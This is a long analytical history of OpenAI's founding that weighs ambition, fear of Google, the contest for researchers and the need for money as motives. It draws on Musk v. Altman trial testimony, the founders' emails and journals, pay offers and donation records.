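On 28 August Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, sent Musk a summary of what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. The summary appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. They would accept Musk having more control if he spent more time on the company, but not if he spent less. They insisted on an "ironclad" agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk's control had to end after an initial two or three years, whatever happened to the other three founders. Field reported that Musk replied, "This is very annoying", and told Zilis to encourage them to go and start a company.

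A week later Zilis told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding between 50% and 60% of the shares. Her message, published by OpenAI (2024), is better evidence than anyone's later testimony because she was close to Musk and wrote it during the negotiation. Brockman testified that Musk said he needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars. If so, Musk's ambitions extended beyond OpenAI, although he has long presented a Martian city as insurance against human extinction.

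The others could accept Musk holding a majority of the shares. In September Brockman and Sutskever proposed giving Musk 51.20% and themselves and Altman 11.01% each, with some of the remainder going to early employees. Musk was OpenAI's biggest donor and was expected to invest heavily in the new company, so he had an ordinary commercial case for the largest stake. Altman thought Musk's proposals undervalued the others' work. He told the jury that he had wanted to "stand up for Greg and Ilya", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

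The seats on the board were harder to settle. Sutskever suggested three for Musk and one each for himself, Brockman and Altman, which would have given Musk half the votes. Musk wanted four of seven seats, a majority. He wrote on 13 September that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would "change quickly". He planned to expand the board to 12 people, or 16 if it really ended up deciding the fate of the world. His four seats would be a quarter of a 16-person board, which he called his minimum comfort level.

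But Musk also wanted all but one of the existing directors to approve any new director. On a board of seven, six would have to agree, so any two could block an appointment. Musk's four directors could have kept the board at seven, and him in control, for as long as he liked. He seems to have meant to share power, since he also wrote that if everyone they had invited onto the board was truly against them, "we should probably lose". But nothing in the plan would have forced him to keep his word.

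Altman testified that Musk promised he would want control only in the early days, but then refused to sign a contract saying so. When the others asked what would happen to his control if he died, Musk supposedly said that perhaps it should pass to his children. Altman called this a "particularly hair-raising moment". OpenAI had told the story about the children in January 2026, before the trial, so Altman didn't invent it for the jury, but its only sources are Musk's opponents. Musk's demand for initial control is beyond doubt because he put it in writing.

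On 15 September Birchall registered a company for Musk called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. Musk later sued over OpenAI's conversion into a business, which makes the registration awkward for him. In 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the conversion before trial and noted evidence that Musk had considered converting OpenAI himself, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

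### "We don't understand your cost function"

Five days after Birchall registered the company, when the parties were close to a deal, Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman a letter with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they had kept their worries to themselves because they feared losing both men as partners.

They told Musk that his proposals gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want this, but they no longer believed he would give up control once he had it. As an example, they said he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he had told them he hated the job and would much rather not do it.

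They also questioned Altman's motives. They wrote that they couldn't fully trust his judgment because "we don't understand your cost function". In machine learning, a cost function is the quantity a system is trained to minimize, so they were asking what Altman was really trying to achieve. They didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and they noted that his reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it related to his political goals.

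This is strong evidence that ambition was a problem by 2017. Brockman and Sutskever had worked with Musk and Altman for almost two years and badly wanted to continue, yet they were still unsure of Altman's motives. But they phrased their doubts as questions, and in the same letter they said he had always found answers that turned out to be "deep and correct". They also credited him with standing firm on the long-term control of AGI when they had been ready to ignore it. His position served his own interests, since he would have lost influence under Musk's plan, but it also matched what he had written in 2015 about concentrated power.

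Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They hadn't pressed Musk on control because they thought their shares were good enough.

Musk replied nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He said he would give no more money until they had firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was just a fool paying for them to create a start-up. His anger is understandable on either account of him, since he had lost a contest for control but also had some reason to suspect that the others would use his donations to build a business without him.

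### Private notes about kings and a billion dollars

Brockman had kept a journal since 2010. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him in court who it was for, he replied, "Myself", according to Cohen in *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*. The journal is some of the best evidence of what a founder wanted, because he wasn't trying to persuade anyone, but its best-known passages date from 2017. Entries about OpenAI from the second half of 2015, if he wrote any, would be much more useful for judging why he helped to found it.

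In a September 2017 journal entry, Brockman wrote that this was the only chance to "get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics", Fortune (2026) reported. Drew reported in The Information that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, used the entry at the trial to argue that greed drove Brockman, whose stake in OpenAI was by then worth close to $30 billion. Brockman had said in his deposition that the mission came first and that money was a secondary consideration that "definitely mattered". The entry supports his statement that money mattered better than his statement that the mission came first, but he wrote it when the founders were dividing up a company, which they were not doing in 2015.

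By 6 November Brockman had written that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also worried that saying they were committed to the nonprofit would be a lie if they became a b-corp three months later, and that taking the nonprofit from Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". In her January 2026 ruling, the judge thought that a jury could read these notes as a sign that Brockman meant to deceive Musk, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI lawsuits. OpenAI replied that Brockman was working out what he could honestly promise, and that he and Sutskever never accepted Musk's terms. On either reading, he was thinking about how to part with Musk, and the notes don't show a plan formed at the founding.

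Another set of notes, which lawyers filed in January 2026, expresses ambition more openly. The writer thinks it better "to become increasingly kings of this industry" and adds, "Being the Kings of AI is not so bad." PC Gamer attributes the notes to Altman without explaining why and dates them to between 2016 and 2018. They may instead come from Brockman's journal, which has the same loose, unfinished sentences. Brockman often wrote down what other people said in meetings, so the words could be someone else's even if he typed them. The remark that Musk has "now given it to us" would fit the period after Musk withdrew from the negotiation.

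Whoever wrote the notes linked ambition directly to rivalry with Google. The writer mentions "race dynamics" with "Demis + brain", meaning Hassabis and probably Google Brain, Google's other main AI research group, and concludes that OpenAI has to "get there first". The writer wanted to win and to beat Hassabis, and may not have separated the two. The notes are good evidence that at least one person at OpenAI enjoyed the prospect of power, but they were written too late, and their authorship is too uncertain, to show why anyone founded it.

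### Telling ambition from fear

The events of 2017 are weak evidence of motives in 2015 because the founders' situation had changed. By 2017, OpenAI had begun to get impressive results, and the founders expected to need billions of dollars and had shares to divide. They may have discovered how much they wanted those shares only when they had to divide them.

Musk cared about control from early on. When Altman discussed donations with him in October 2015, Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. But that year he accepted a place as one of five decision-makers and then as one of two co-chairs. In November he proposed an independent nonprofit that would put any surplus into its own reserves. If he already intended to control AGI himself, he did little to secure that control through the legal arrangements.

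An ambitious founder will want control, but so will one who is terrified of AGI in the wrong hands and trusts only his own judgment. Their motives are easier to tell apart when they could make AGI safer by giving up some of their power. The frightened founder should be willing to accept binding limits on himself, since they would protect the world if he turned out to be wrong, while the ambitious one will prefer promises he can break.

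Musk does badly on this test in 2017. The others offered him initial control with a guaranteed end, and he called the discussion annoying. On this point, Altman's testimony about the unsigned contract is consistent with the notes Zilis sent Musk at the time. Musk was also willing to weaken OpenAI to help his own companies. In June 2017 he hired Andrej Karpathy, one of its founding researchers, to work on Tesla's vision system, and wrote that "the OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me". Fear of Google does not easily explain why he took a leading researcher from the laboratory he hoped would restrain Google.

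Musk's departure from OpenAI in February 2018 is more ambiguous. He told Zilis that he would try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla, and that OpenAI had little chance of being a serious force if he concentrated on AI at Tesla. He had also come to believe that only Tesla could raise enough money to compete with Google, and he gave a friend the same explanation privately that November. He later declined the shares that OpenAI repeatedly offered him, so by then he doesn't seem to have wanted money from OpenAI. He may have honestly believed that his own company was humanity's best chance, which is compatible with fear, but that belief also favored a plan that put him in charge.

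Altman's best defence is that he took no shares when OpenAI created its for-profit arm. In August 2018 he told Musk, "I'm not doing this for the money anyway", and said he liked the idea of having no conflict of interest. But he also wrote that he might want shares if OpenAI turned out to be building something valuable that wasn't AGI. In 2022 he told Musk that he had no equity "and never have", though in court he confirmed that he had an indirect interest through YC. Taking no shares is some evidence against greed but little evidence against ambition, because a chief executive can have great power over a company without owning any of it.

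Altman's treatment of people who could restrain him is better evidence. In 2015 he wanted a board to control dangerous releases, but it would have been a weak check on him because he would have sat on it and helped choose its other members. By 2023 he faced directors willing to oppose him. Helen Toner, one of them, agreed in her deposition that he had dragged his feet over adding board members when some directors wanted another AI safety expert. Her colleague Tasha McCauley testified that the board dismissed him that November partly because he had misrepresented which changes to the GPT-4 model had passed a safety review. Both women had voted to remove him and lost their seats when he returned five days later, and Altman told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy. If the two women are right, he was putting his own freedom of action ahead of safety by 2023. But by then he had been chief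 executive for four years and was under pressure to release products, neither of which was true when he wrote to Musk in May 2015.

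## The case that the contest for researchers shaped the founding

Neither Altman nor Musk was an AI researcher, so whatever their reasons for wanting AGI, they needed experts in deep learning to build it. This method of training many-layered neural networks had transformed AI since 2012. In his first email about the laboratory, Altman counted only about 50 top experts. Google and Facebook already employed many leading researchers and were bidding for more.

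On this explanation, the founders designed OpenAI to attract a small group of experts. The nonprofit structure, the freedom to publish, the shares from YC and the talk of benefiting humanity all helped to persuade them to turn down better-paid jobs.

### Why so few people mattered so much

In February 2016, Sutskever wrote to Musk that "powerful ideas are produced by top people" and that huge computer clusters, though worth having, "play a less important role" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). If he was right, a rich newcomer could not overtake Google just by buying hardware, but ten well-chosen people might compete with a much larger laboratory. Altman's June 2015 plan to start with seven to ten people fits this view.

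Altman told the jury that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead that the effort would be hopeless (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Yet in May 2015 he had told Musk that he thought many of the top researchers would join. His confidence about recruiting may have made the project seem possible to him. In June he asked Musk to visit the laboratory about once a month, partly to help with "getting the best people to be part of it", and added that Musk's public support alone would still help with recruiting.

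Musk testified that Google had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent". He exaggerated, since OpenAI found most of its first team outside Google. But Google had enough of all three that any serious competitor had to offer researchers something Google didn't.

### The dinner, Napa and the first offers

Serious recruitment began at a dinner in August 2015, which Brockman described in an early blog post, *#define CTO OpenAI*. The guests included Musk, Altman, Sutskever, Brockman and "a handful of others". He wrote that everyone had brought their own ideas, but Musk and Altman had a "crisp vision" of building safe AI for humanity's benefit. This may have been the dinner at which Musk asked whether Hassabis was evil, but Brockman's post doesn't mention the question.

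University of Toronto's *This U of T alum is leading AI research* traces the idea of a nonprofit AI company to a restaurant meeting that Sutskever attended. The idea may have been new to him, but Altman had proposed a nonprofit to Musk three months earlier. The researchers therefore joined a project whose purpose Altman and Musk had already chosen, and they are unlikely to have been its original cause.

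Brockman had recently left Stripe and wanted to help. He and Altman began gathering a team but lacked what he called an "AI technical visionary". Brockman had been interested in AI since a gap year after high school, but he was a software engineer with little training in machine learning. No serious researcher was likely to join a laboratory led only by him and Altman.

Brockman also faced what he has called a "symmetry problem", according to Summify, which publishes machine-made summaries of interviews. He presumably meant that each candidate was waiting for the others to commit. To solve it, he invited the researchers he had identified to a gathering in Napa, California, before there were any official offers or an organisation to join. They discussed a technical plan that began with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and unsupervised learning, in which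 it learns from data that people haven't labelled.

Wojciech Zaremba, one of the guests, was finishing a doctorate at New York University. He had overslept and missed the start of his first meeting with Brockman, according to *Only 4 of OpenAI's 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* (2024). In Napa he met Altman, Sutskever, John Schulman and Andrej Karpathy. The gathering helped Brockman recruit because people could judge their future colleagues for themselves, which was more persuasive than his promises.

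By 22 November Brockman was sending out formal offers with a standard salary of $175,000. Recruits would also become advisers to YC and receive 0.25% of each batch of start-ups it funded while they were there. Brockman promised to help them with visas and pay for trips to present their work at conferences. Musk thought the template was fine but preferred a cash bonus that staff could convert into YC or SpaceX shares.

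Brockman gave a similar account in Business Insider's *We talked to the tech chief of Elon Musk's new company*. He said OpenAI grew out of "a bunch of conversations", and that he and the others then focused on finding the right structure and people.

At the trial Musk claimed much of the credit, saying he had "recruited the key people, taught them everything I know" (Reuters, *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, 2026). The emails suggest that Brockman and Altman did most of the recruiting. The Verge reported that in November Musk told Altman he was "super impressed with everyone so far", which sounds like a backer meeting a team that others had assembled. But Musk's money and reputation helped, and he was more involved in the effort to recruit Sutskever.

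### Sutskever leaves Google

Sutskever was the recruit OpenAI most needed. In 2012, as a doctoral student in Toronto, he worked with Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton on an image-recognition system that beat its competitors by a wide margin and led much of the field to take up deep learning. Google bought their small company the following year and hired all three.

In November 2015 Sutskever was still at Google but already closely involved in planning OpenAI. Altman wanted him on the board, and on 22 November Brockman told Musk that he, Altman and Sutskever were thinking about names. But by Musk's account, Sutskever was wavering while Google's leaders tried to keep him.

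Sutskever was still undecided on the day of the launch. At 11:30 that morning Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make offers to the whole team. Musk asked, "Has Ilya come back with a solid yes?" He offered to phone anyone who was wavering, and said he had told a member of his staff that this was his "absolute top priority". At 12:15 Altman replied that Sutskever was "committed committed" and had just given his word. Twenty minutes later he told Musk that the news would come out at 1:30, so Sutskever had accepted only about an hour before the planned release. The announcement, as reposted in the Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI announced*, calls him the research director and "one of the world experts in machine learning".

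The exchange also complicates Musk's claim to have recruited Sutskever. Musk had to ask Altman for the answer, so he wasn't handling the last conversation himself, though he may have done a good deal to persuade Sutskever earlier.

Sutskever told the jury that he had turned down $6 million a year from Google. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v Altman trial week 3* (2026) says the job was at DeepMind, while Wang mentions only Google, which owned it. Statements made years before the trial give good reason to believe that the offer was very large. In February 2016 Brockman worried about what would happen if Google started "throwing around the numbers they threw at Ilya". Sutskever also told The New York Times that he had turned down pay several times higher than what OpenAI paid him. The Verge's *Inside Elon Musk's messy breakup with OpenAI* says OpenAI paid him more than $1.9 million in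 2016, so $6 million would have been about three times as much.

Sutskever gave up perhaps $4 million a year to join OpenAI. His pay there was low compared with the other bids for him, but very high by almost any other standard. Google had also bought his company, so he could probably afford to give up the money more easily than a graduate student could. His OpenAI shares are now worth about $7 billion, but they can't have been his reason for joining, because OpenAI was then a nonprofit and had no shares to give him.

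Before he sued OpenAI, Musk said that hiring Sutskever had ended his friendship with Page. Fortune (2023) reported the account he gave his biographer, and he later told the jury that Page "refused to speak to me ever again". Every account comes from Musk, and Page hasn't given his own under oath.

### How much the others gave up

On 21 February 2016 Brockman sent Musk a list of what OpenAI was paying and what its competitors were offering. The list is the best evidence of the size of the pay gap, because Brockman was asking for advice about real offers and had little reason to flatter anyone.

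| Who | Yearly pay | Source of the pay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founding team | $275,000, plus 0.25% of YC stock | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's new recruits | $175,000, plus a target bonus of $125,000 | OpenAI |
| John Schulman | $250,000 in total | Offer from DeepMind |
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million | Spoken offer from Facebook |
| Andrew Tulloch, a candidate | $800,000, much of it in shares | Job at Facebook |
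| Ian Goodfellow, a candidate | $165,000, plus $600,000 in shares | Job at Google |

The table's largest gap is Zaremba's. His $275,000 salary at OpenAI was 22% of Facebook's $1.25 million, a difference of $975,000 a year. The gap was even larger when he decided to join, because OpenAI had offered the founding team $175,000, or 14% of Facebook's figure. It added $100,000 the day after the launch. Zaremba told Wired in 2016 that the money other companies offered him was "borderline crazy". But Facebook had not put its offer in writing, and the final one might have been lower.

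The YC shares reduce the gap. Brockman reckoned that 0.12% of YC stock was worth the same as a $125,000 bonus, after discounting it by 20% for each of the eight years before anyone could sell it. Without that discount, he thought it would eventually be worth about $750,000. On the same basis, the founding team's 0.25% was worth about $260,000 at the time and could become more than $1.5 million. If this was a yearly grant, Zaremba's package was worth about $535,000 a year, or 43% of Facebook's offer. He might have come out ahead if YC's companies did as well as Brockman expected. Taking most of one's pay in YC stock was a big risk, but the choice was less selfless than the salaries alone suggest.

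Schulman seems not to have given up any money by joining OpenAI. He thought he could easily get DeepMind to offer $300,000, but the salary and YC shares OpenAI originally offered were together worth about $435,000 by Brockman's method. He was also close to finishing his doctorate at Berkeley, according to Manke, who interviewed him for the university, so he had no large salary to leave.

OpenAI's best-known recruits therefore made very different sacrifices. The pay cuts are the strongest reply to the view that the mission was just a slogan, because people don't usually give up several hundred thousand dollars a year for a slogan they don't believe. Zaremba's and Sutskever's choices are good evidence that they wanted something OpenAI offered and richer companies didn't.

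The researchers' motives are harder to determine. They may have believed in spreading AI's benefits, or feared what Google would do with it. They may also have wanted to work with one another, publish freely or help run a laboratory instead of joining someone else's. Researchers often accept lower pay for such things. On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk that the team was saying of DeepMind, "they unfortunately dont have 'do the right thing' on their side". This supports the moral explanation, but Altman was relaying the words of unnamed colleagues to Musk, who was funding the laboratory.

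The sacrifices are also evidence only of the recruits' own motives. Zaremba could have believed in the mission even if Altman had written it cynically.

### DeepMind's expected counteroffers

Altman wrote on 11 December that DeepMind was going to give everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers tomorrow to try to kill it". He said its people had been "literally cornering people at NIPS", the main machine-learning conference of the year. He proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

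Altman was passing on something he had "just got word" of, and he didn't name his source. Brockman's February list gives little support to the word "massive", because the only DeepMind offer on it, Schulman's, is by far the smallest of the outside figures. DeepMind may have offered other people more, and Google clearly offered Sutskever a fortune. But the published emails don't show that DeepMind tried to buy the whole team, or that it wanted to destroy OpenAI rather than hire good researchers.

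The extra $100,000 that Brockman and Altman gave everyone was also too small to match a very large offer. Altman called it a "good signal" that OpenAI would look after people over time. He and Brockman also asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers, so they were relying on loyalty and using the money to strengthen it.

By February Brockman was wondering whether low pay might even be useful. Tulloch was close to accepting but worried about the pay cut, and Brockman asked Musk whether to tell him to join only if he was excited enough to work for less. Offering low pay attracts fewer people, but those who come are more likely to care about the work. Musk preferred to pay more.

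### The announcement as a recruiting document

Musk's remark that the "whole point" of the announcement was to attract talent is the best-known evidence that the mission was a recruiting device. He made the remark on 8 December, when he sent Altman his draft of the announcement's opening paragraphs, and added that he wasn't sure Brockman "totally gets that".

This was unfair to Brockman. On 22 November he had told Musk it was most important that the message appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Musk then wanted to appeal more to the general public, because there was "a lot of value to having the public root for us", and suggested putting the details for recruits in a longer version. Sixteen days later he had adopted Brockman's view and seems to have forgotten that Brockman held it first. Musk's earlier advice to appeal to the public also shows that "whole point"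 was an overstatement.

The founders wrote with researchers in mind. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion instead of $100 million so that OpenAI would not sound "hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. In their drafts of the announcement, he and Altman both acknowledged that the pay was low and hoped that the goal and structure were "what matters most to the best in the field". The published version included a promise that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", which was attractive to people who had built their reputations on publications. Within a month, Sutskever was privately defending openness partly on the grounds that it helped recruitment.

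The founders could have used the mission to recruit researchers and also believed in it. Their statements to people they weren't trying to hire are better evidence of what they believed. Altman and Musk had written to each other about spreading AI widely before the recruiting document was written, though they probably gave the idea more prominence because it appealed to researchers.

### What the contest can explain

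The need for researchers explains a good deal about OpenAI's form, including the YC shares and the optional SpaceX shares, the size of the public pledge and some of the emphasis on openness. It may also have affected the timing, although the founders were already polishing the announcement three days before Altman heard about DeepMind's plans.

The nonprofit structure is harder to explain by the contest for researchers. Californian start-ups usually offer their own shares to attract people who could earn more elsewhere, and the founders gave that up by choosing a nonprofit. They had to offer shares in other companies instead, which was awkward and which Musk thought would muddle incentives. At one point he suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it, which would have been the obvious choice if the founders had cared only about hiring. Altman had proposed a nonprofit in May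 because he wanted the technology to belong to the world, though the founders may have calculated that idealistic researchers would prefer one.

The shortage of researchers also does not explain why anyone wanted a new laboratory. Altman had no AI laboratory to staff before he proposed this one. Musk could have hired researchers for Tesla, as he did when he hired Karpathy away from OpenAI in 2017. They sought researchers because they had already decided to build AGI, or at least to see whether they could.

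The case is stronger for the people they hired. Zaremba and Schulman were choosing among jobs, and Brockman's gathering gave them a chance to work with colleagues they admired. That may have been reason enough to join, even if they never worried about Google. In an email after the launch, Musk told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" but had "right on our side". He called recruitment "our most important consideration" and advised them to look for brilliant people who hadn't yet finished their degrees, so that OpenAI could hire them before they made a breakthrough.

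## The case that money shaped the founding

The founders needed funders before they could hire anyone. On this account, the search for money shaped OpenAI more than fear of Google did. That would explain why Altman gave Musk so much say, why the founders announced a sum that OpenAI never received, and why they later added a for-profit company.

### The first requests

In a June 2015 email, Altman proposed a governing group made up of himself and four billionaires: Musk, Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz. None of the four was an AI researcher. Altman didn't ask for donations in the email, and he may have valued their experience of running companies and charities. But he would probably have included someone who wasn't rich if he had wanted only good advice.

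By October Altman was asking Musk for money. According to The Verge's summary of the email, Altman suggested starting with a $100 million commitment by Musk and asked whether he could give an additional $30 million over five years. Taken literally, that is a request for $130 million, but $100 million was probably the target for all donors and $30 million was Musk's part of it, or $6 million a year. OpenAI later wrote that Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Altman also discussed in the email what other donors might do, which would have mattered less if Musk was paying for everything.

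Altman hoped to have Gates "locked down next week". He thought Mark Zuckerberg probably wouldn't contribute, because Facebook had its own AI laboratory. Even considering Zuckerberg fits poorly with the fear explanation. Facebook was one of the few companies that might have come to dominate AI, so a founder who feared corporate control of AGI had reason to be wary of Zuckerberg's money. But Altman may have feared only Google, or thought a donation would give Zuckerberg no power.

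Musk's money gave him power. He answered the October request by insisting that they discuss governance first. In its counterclaims against him, OpenAI (2025) says that in November he offered to become more involved on condition that the laboratory did not operate under YC, and that the others agreed. The YC arrangement suited Altman, and the need for Musk's money is a good explanation of why he gave it up, though he also wanted Musk's name.

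### The $1 billion pledge

The planned funding rose from $100 million to $1 billion on 22 November 2015, when Musk replied to Brockman's draft announcement. Musk said $100 million would look hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He added, "This is real," and promised to cover any shortfall.

The founders chose the $1 billion figure mainly for its effect on readers, especially the researchers they hoped to hire. Musk was editing a blog post, and nobody in the published emails calculates that the laboratory needs $1 billion or discusses how to spend it. The founders announced that their donors had committed the full sum, but said they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

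On 25 February 2016, eleven weeks after OpenAI's launch, Altman asked Musk whether he could give $20 million a year for three years, according to The Tech Emails Files, an online collection of court documents. That would have come to $60 million, or 6% of the $1 billion pledge. Since Altman had to ask, the two men had apparently not agreed on a timetable for the billion. If other donors had added $15 million a year, OpenAI would have taken almost 29 years to reach $1 billion at the combined rate of $35 million a year.

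### What the donors gave

Musk initially donated at the rate Altman had requested. The judge's ruling, as reproduced by FindLaw, records donations of $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, plus $12.7 million for office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. He gave about $38 million in total, or roughly $25 million without the rent, equivalent to five quarterly payments.

Musk's payments stopped in the summer of 2017, during the dispute over control. Lopatto (2026) quoted an email in which Birchall explained that Musk had paused them until Brockman and Sutskever "came to terms on the right path moving forward". Altman testified that this left OpenAI in "a very tough position", running "on a shoestring" with very little cash in reserve, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*.

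| Date | Amount | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | $100 million | Probable target for all donors |
| December 2015 | $1 billion | Commitment the founders announced |
| February 2016 | $60 million | Altman's request to Musk, over three years |
| 2016 to 2020 | About $38 million | Musk's donations, including rent |
| 2016 to 2020 | $133.2 million | All donations to OpenAI |
| July 2019 | $1 billion | Microsoft's investment in the for-profit company |

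The total for all donors comes from OpenAI's tax filings, which it cited in its October 2025 motion. The total is 13% of the pledge and averages about $27 million a year. The original $100 million target was therefore a much better forecast than the figure Musk replaced it with.

Musk gave about 29% of the total. TechSpot reported his claim that his $38 million was around 60% of OpenAI's funding, but that could be true only for a shorter period in which OpenAI raised about $63 million. In 2023 he posted that he gave $100 million. When OpenAI's lawyer pressed him at the trial, he conceded the $38 million figure "in strict monetary terms" but said he had also contributed his reputation and ideas, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He told the court that OpenAI would not exist without him.

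OpenAI's lawyers tried to reduce Musk's contribution further by arguing that, legally, he had given OpenAI no cash, because he paid intermediary charities that then passed the money on. The judge refused to decide the case on that basis, noting that nobody had identified an occasion when the intermediaries failed to forward his money as directed.

OpenAI now presents the missing money as Musk's broken promise, but everyone who agreed to publish the inflated funding figure is responsible for it. On a literal reading, Musk did owe the difference, which was more than $860 million by the end of 2020. But he had set no date for paying it, and he left the board in February 2018. Altman also knew within weeks of the launch that he was asking Musk for far less than the public had been led to expect.

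### Cheap computing from Microsoft

OpenAI also needed computing power, and Microsoft was interested from the start. According to the judge's ruling, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, sent the launch announcement to his executives the next day. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a draft agreement that Altman forwarded to Musk in September 2016. Under the draft, Microsoft would supply $60 million of computing over three years for $10 million. In return, OpenAI would try Microsoft's software and "evangelize" it to other developers.

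Musk replied that the terms made him nauseous. He wanted Microsoft to donate spare computing time without any contract. Altman said that he had disliked the marketing clause too and that Microsoft had already agreed to drop it, but his team wanted the capacity guaranteed. Four days later Musk's chief of staff reported that Microsoft would accept a deal that required no marketing and let either side leave at any time. Musk agreed, provided Microsoft didn't use the deal in its own publicity. He wrote that not looking like Microsoft's marketing tool was worth far more than $50 million.

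At list prices, Microsoft's discount on computing was worth $50 million, more than Musk gave in total. OpenAI may not have used all of it, and the computing would have cost Microsoft less than the list price. Still, Musk was prepared to lose the deal to protect OpenAI's independence, so money was not his first concern in 2016. He could take this position more easily than the people who had to run the experiments.

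OpenAI rented computing power from Google. In December 2018 Altman told Musk he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing "from Google to Microsoft". Renting machines to OpenAI gave Google no vote there, so the founders could fear Google and be its customers without contradiction. But they were helping to fund the business they had set out to rival, presumably because they needed the machines.

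### Why donations stopped being enough

In December 2016, Musk wrote that the nonprofit structure might have been a mistake, complaining of a lack of urgency. It was Sutskever who made the financial argument, six months later.

In February 2016 Sutskever thought that large computer clusters mattered less than good researchers, but by June 2017 he had changed his mind. Neural networks are usually trained on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. He explained to Musk that until recently a laboratory with more GPUs could run more experiments but could not run a single large experiment much faster, so a university could compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to combine hundreds of GPUs on one experiment, and Sutskever estimated that the smallest competitive cluster was 10 to 100 times larger than before.

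He set out the consequences on 12 July in a memo called "The business of building AGI". He argued that breakthroughs had historically come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of their ideas if they wait much longer for results. A laboratory's discoveries therefore depended on how much computing it could do in about a week. OpenAI had 600 GPUs. He estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 and Facebook's laboratory 15,000 to 20,000.

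Sutskever wanted 5,000 machines as soon as possible. He estimated that they would cost no more than $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. That was less than the $20 million a year Musk had been giving, although OpenAI also had salaries to pay. Generous donors could still fund this step, but Sutskever expected hardware spending to grow exponentially every year and thought that building AGI might take up to $10 billion in hardware. At the average rate of OpenAI's donations, raising $10 billion would take about 375 years.

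Musk seems to have accepted the argument. The day after Sutskever sent the memo, Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had definitely been right early on but might no longer be. By late August, Brockman and Sutskever thought the data centre they needed would by itself cost $100 million, as much as the founders had once planned to raise for everything.

When the negotiations with Musk collapsed in September, the founders went back to seeking donations. Brockman and Sutskever thought they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars with a determined effort, while Altman was confident only of tens of millions. Altman also said that Holden Karnofsky, a prominent figure in philanthropy, disliked the move towards a for-profit company and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had made no firm commitment. In 2018 OpenAI tried to raise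 $100 million and got just under $50 million, so Altman's caution was justified.

In January 2018 the founders also considered an initial coin offering, in which OpenAI would have sold digital tokens to the public. Members of its safety team objected, and Musk refused to support the plan because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility. Karpathy, by then at Tesla, told Musk that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing. That was nearly twice what OpenAI's donors gave in five years. The full $1 billion would have paid for only four years at that rate. Brockman reported that the rich people he and Sutskever had approached had some appetite for donating but a "very large appetite" for investing.

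Altman's solution was the for-profit company that OpenAI announced in March 2019. Investors and employees could share in its profits up to a fixed limit, and the nonprofit would control the company and own any profits above it. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in. Under these limits, the company could pay out more than $250 billion before the nonprofit received the remainder, according to testimony the judge cited. That July, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, more than seven times the total donors gave from 2016 to 2020.

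In a draft of the announcement, OpenAI explained that it had needed to grow much faster than planned and hadn't been able to raise enough money as a nonprofit. This was a public justification, but Sutskever's private memo and later events support it. OpenAI says that training GPT-3, which it released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing as training GPT-1 had two years earlier.

The need for capital was probably not the only reason OpenAI changed its structure. In November 2017 Brockman wrote in his private notes that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that he and others were thinking of switching to a for-profit. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. He may have been including money from the first investors. If he wasn't, OpenAI could have continued as a nonprofit for some time,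 and he wanted the new structure so that it could grow.

The change surprised even Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. When he saw OpenAI's commercial plans in March 2018, he wondered whether its big donors knew about them. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open project to bring researchers together so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

### Why the founders chose a nonprofit

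A nonprofit was an odd choice if money was the founders' main concern in 2015, because it has no shares to sell and has to find donors. A company funded by investors was an obvious alternative, since investors, including Musk, had backed DeepMind before Google bought it. Musk did suggest an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit in November 2015, but he was worried about the researchers' incentives, not about raising money.

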